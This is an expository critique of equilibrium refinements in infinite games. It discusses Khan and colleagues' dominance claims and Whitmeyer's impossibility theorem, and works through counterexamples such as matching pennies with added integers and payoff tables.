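A strategy is strictly dominated if some mixture of finitely many other strategies does better against everything the opponents might do. Khan and colleagues criticise sharing rules, which choose the payoffs at jumps, for allowing equilibria in strictly dominated strategies. In one of their examples, each player chooses a number from 0 to 1. Player 2 receives 2 for choosing 0, and otherwise receives the number chosen. Player 1 also receives the number chosen if it is positive, but for choosing 0 receives 2 if player 2 also chooses 0, and nothing otherwise. Both should choose 0. But if we approximate the game by ever finer grids that leave out 0, both players choose 1 and receive 1. Approximating it by finite games that eventually include every strategy avoids this mistake.

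Including every strategy does not always keep players away from dominated strategies, however. In August 2026, Whitmeyer (2026), in *TANSTAAFE*, an abbreviation of "There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Equilibrium", proved that no universal solution can do so. The proof uses matching pennies with added integers. Each player chooses heads, tails or a positive integer. If both choose a side of the coin, they play matching pennies. Otherwise, a player who names $n$ earns a bonus of

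$$r_n = \frac{n}{2(n+1)}$$

from the other player, and if both name integers, the bonuses are subtracted. Player 1's payoffs begin like this:

| | Heads | Tails | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 | −1/4 | −1/3 | −3/8 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 | −1/4 | −1/3 | −3/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/12 | −1/8 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 0 | −1/24 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/24 | 0 |

The bonus rises with $n$, so $n+1$ strictly dominates $n$ for every integer $n$. Neither heads nor tails is strictly dominated, because each can earn 1, the highest payoff in the game.

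Every integer is a dominated strategy, so suppose that in some equilibrium both players are certain to show heads or tails. Player 1 could deviate to naming 1 and get 1/4, so player 1's equilibrium payoff must be at least 1/4. The same is true of player 2. But the two payoffs add up to 0, so no such equilibrium exists.

Whitmeyer's theorem allows any rule, probabilistic or not, that turns the payoffs a strategy might earn into a single number, as long as a constant positive payoff gets a positive number. A rule ignores a set of the opponent's strategies if changing the payoffs on that set never changes the number. The only equilibrium condition is that, in a zero-sum game, no pair of pure deviations may get a positive number for both players. If the rules ignored all the integers, naming 1 would get a positive number for both players. So no solution concept can meet this condition, always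 exist, and always ignore the whole set of strictly dominated strategies.

A solution can still assign probability 0 to each strictly dominated strategy individually. One such solution is a limit of equilibria of finite games that eventually include every strategy. Once these games contain a strictly dominated strategy and the mixture that dominates it, the strategy has probability 0 in all their equilibria, and therefore in the limit. Whitmeyer concludes that every bounded game with finitely many players has an equilibrium of this kind.

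In the game with added integers, it is an equilibrium for both players to name $k$ if the integers stop at $k$. As $k$ grows, these equilibria accumulate at diffuse strategies, which give each integer probability 0 and the set of all integers probability 1. Whitmeyer notes that in 2021 Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva found an equilibrium with the same feature in a modified larger-integer game, but for one particular solution concept.

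The conflict arises even when the lower and upper values are equal. If both players name 99, neither can gain as much as 0.005 by switching, and larger integers reduce the possible gain further, so the game has value 0. But even these approximate equilibria require dominated strategies. If both players avoided all the integers, at least one would receive 0 or less and could gain almost 1/2 by naming a large integer, so no such pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/2.

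Players may also end up with dominated strategies even when they have undominated ones. Suppose that player 1 in the larger-integer game may pay player 2 a fee of 1/2 for nothing in return. Paying the fee is strictly dominated by naming the same integer without it, and naming an integer without the fee is never strictly dominated. In a sequence of finite games, let player 1 name integers up to $k$ without the fee and up to $k+2$ with it, while player 2 can name integers up to $k+1$. Player 1 can win against $k+1$ only by naming $k+2$ and paying the fee, for a payoff of 1/2. Player 2 cannot do better than naming $k+1$, so these two choices form an equilibrium.

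These finite games eventually include every strategy, so the limit is a finitely approximable equilibrium, in which player 1 pays a pointless fee with probability 1. We can exclude this equilibrium by requiring each finite game that contains an integer with the fee to contain the same integer without it. But Khan and colleagues require only that the finite games eventually include every strategy, which isn't enough to support their claim that their refined equilibria avoid strictly dominated strategies.

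### Repeated deletion of dominated strategies

Khan and colleagues also propose a stricter refinement, based on weak dominance. A strategy is weakly dominated if some mixture of finitely many strategies never does worse and sometimes does better. In each finite game, they delete all weakly dominated strategies, repeat until none remain, and take an equilibrium of the reduced game. The refined equilibria are the limits of these equilibria. According to their Theorem C, refined equilibria exist in every game and "put no mass on the set of iteratively weakly dominated strategies".

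No solution of the larger-integer game can satisfy that last claim. Every integer is weakly dominated by the next, so the first round of deletion removes them all, but any probability on the integers, finitely additive or not, gives the set of all integers probability 1.

The 2025 draft makes the same claim, although it also solves a version of the game in which every integer is strictly dominated. Players in that version receive a bonus that rises with their integer, win or lose, and the equilibria lie beyond every integer. Whitmeyer's impossibility theorem also contradicts the claim, because it shows that no equilibrium of the game with matching pennies gives the integers probability 0.

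Khan and colleagues argue that each dominated strategy eventually disappears from the finite games. Each would then have probability 0, but countably many of them can together have positive probability if the probability is not countably additive.

The claim also fails, though more mildly, in another of their examples. Two players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and each wants to choose half of the other's number, but both receive 0 if either chooses 0. The first round of deletion removes 0 and everything above 1/2, the second removes everything above 1/4, and so on, so no strategy survives all the rounds. In the refined equilibria, both players choose just above 0. Any finite number of rounds removes strategies with total probability 0, but all the rounds together remove strategies with total probability 1.

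After the first round, even a single dominated strategy may survive in the finite games. Suppose player 1 chooses left or right, and player 2 passes or names a positive integer $n$. The payoffs to players 1 and 2 are:

| | Player 2: pass | Player 2: name $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: left | 0, 0 | 1, $1-1/n$ |
| Player 1: right | 1, 2 | 0, $1-1/n$ |

Each integer strictly dominates the one before it, so the first round of deletion removes all the integers. Player 2 can then only pass, so the second round removes left. This leaves right and pass, which is an ordinary equilibrium. But if the integers stop at some $k \ge 2$, nothing dominates $k$. Left and $k$ are best replies to each other, and this equilibrium survives every round of deletion in the finite game. In the limit, player 1 chooses left with probability 1, although left is iteratively dominated in the full game.

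Theorem C also states that the refined equilibria are upper hemicontinuous, meaning that if payoffs converge, limits of refined equilibria are refined equilibria of the limiting game. This fails even in a finite game. Let player 2 choose left or right and receive 1 for left and 0 for right. Player 1 chooses top or bottom and receives:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 0 | 1 |
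| Player 1: bottom | ε | 0 |

If ε is positive, the first round removes only right, and the second removes top, so the refined equilibrium is bottom and left. If ε is 0, bottom is weakly dominated, so the first round removes it along with right, and the refined equilibrium is top and left. Player 1 therefore keeps choosing bottom as ε shrinks to 0, even though the refined equilibrium of the limiting game has player 1 choosing top.

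These objections apply to the July version of the paper; RePEc's *Report NEP-GTH-2026-08-24* (2026) lists a revision from August. The objections don't affect the existence theorem. A weaker statement about dominance also holds in games with finitely many players: every strategy that is weakly dominated in the original game has probability 0 in each refined equilibrium. The finite games eventually include that strategy, the mixture that dominates it, and a choice by the opponents against which the mixture does better, so the first round of deletion removes the strategy.
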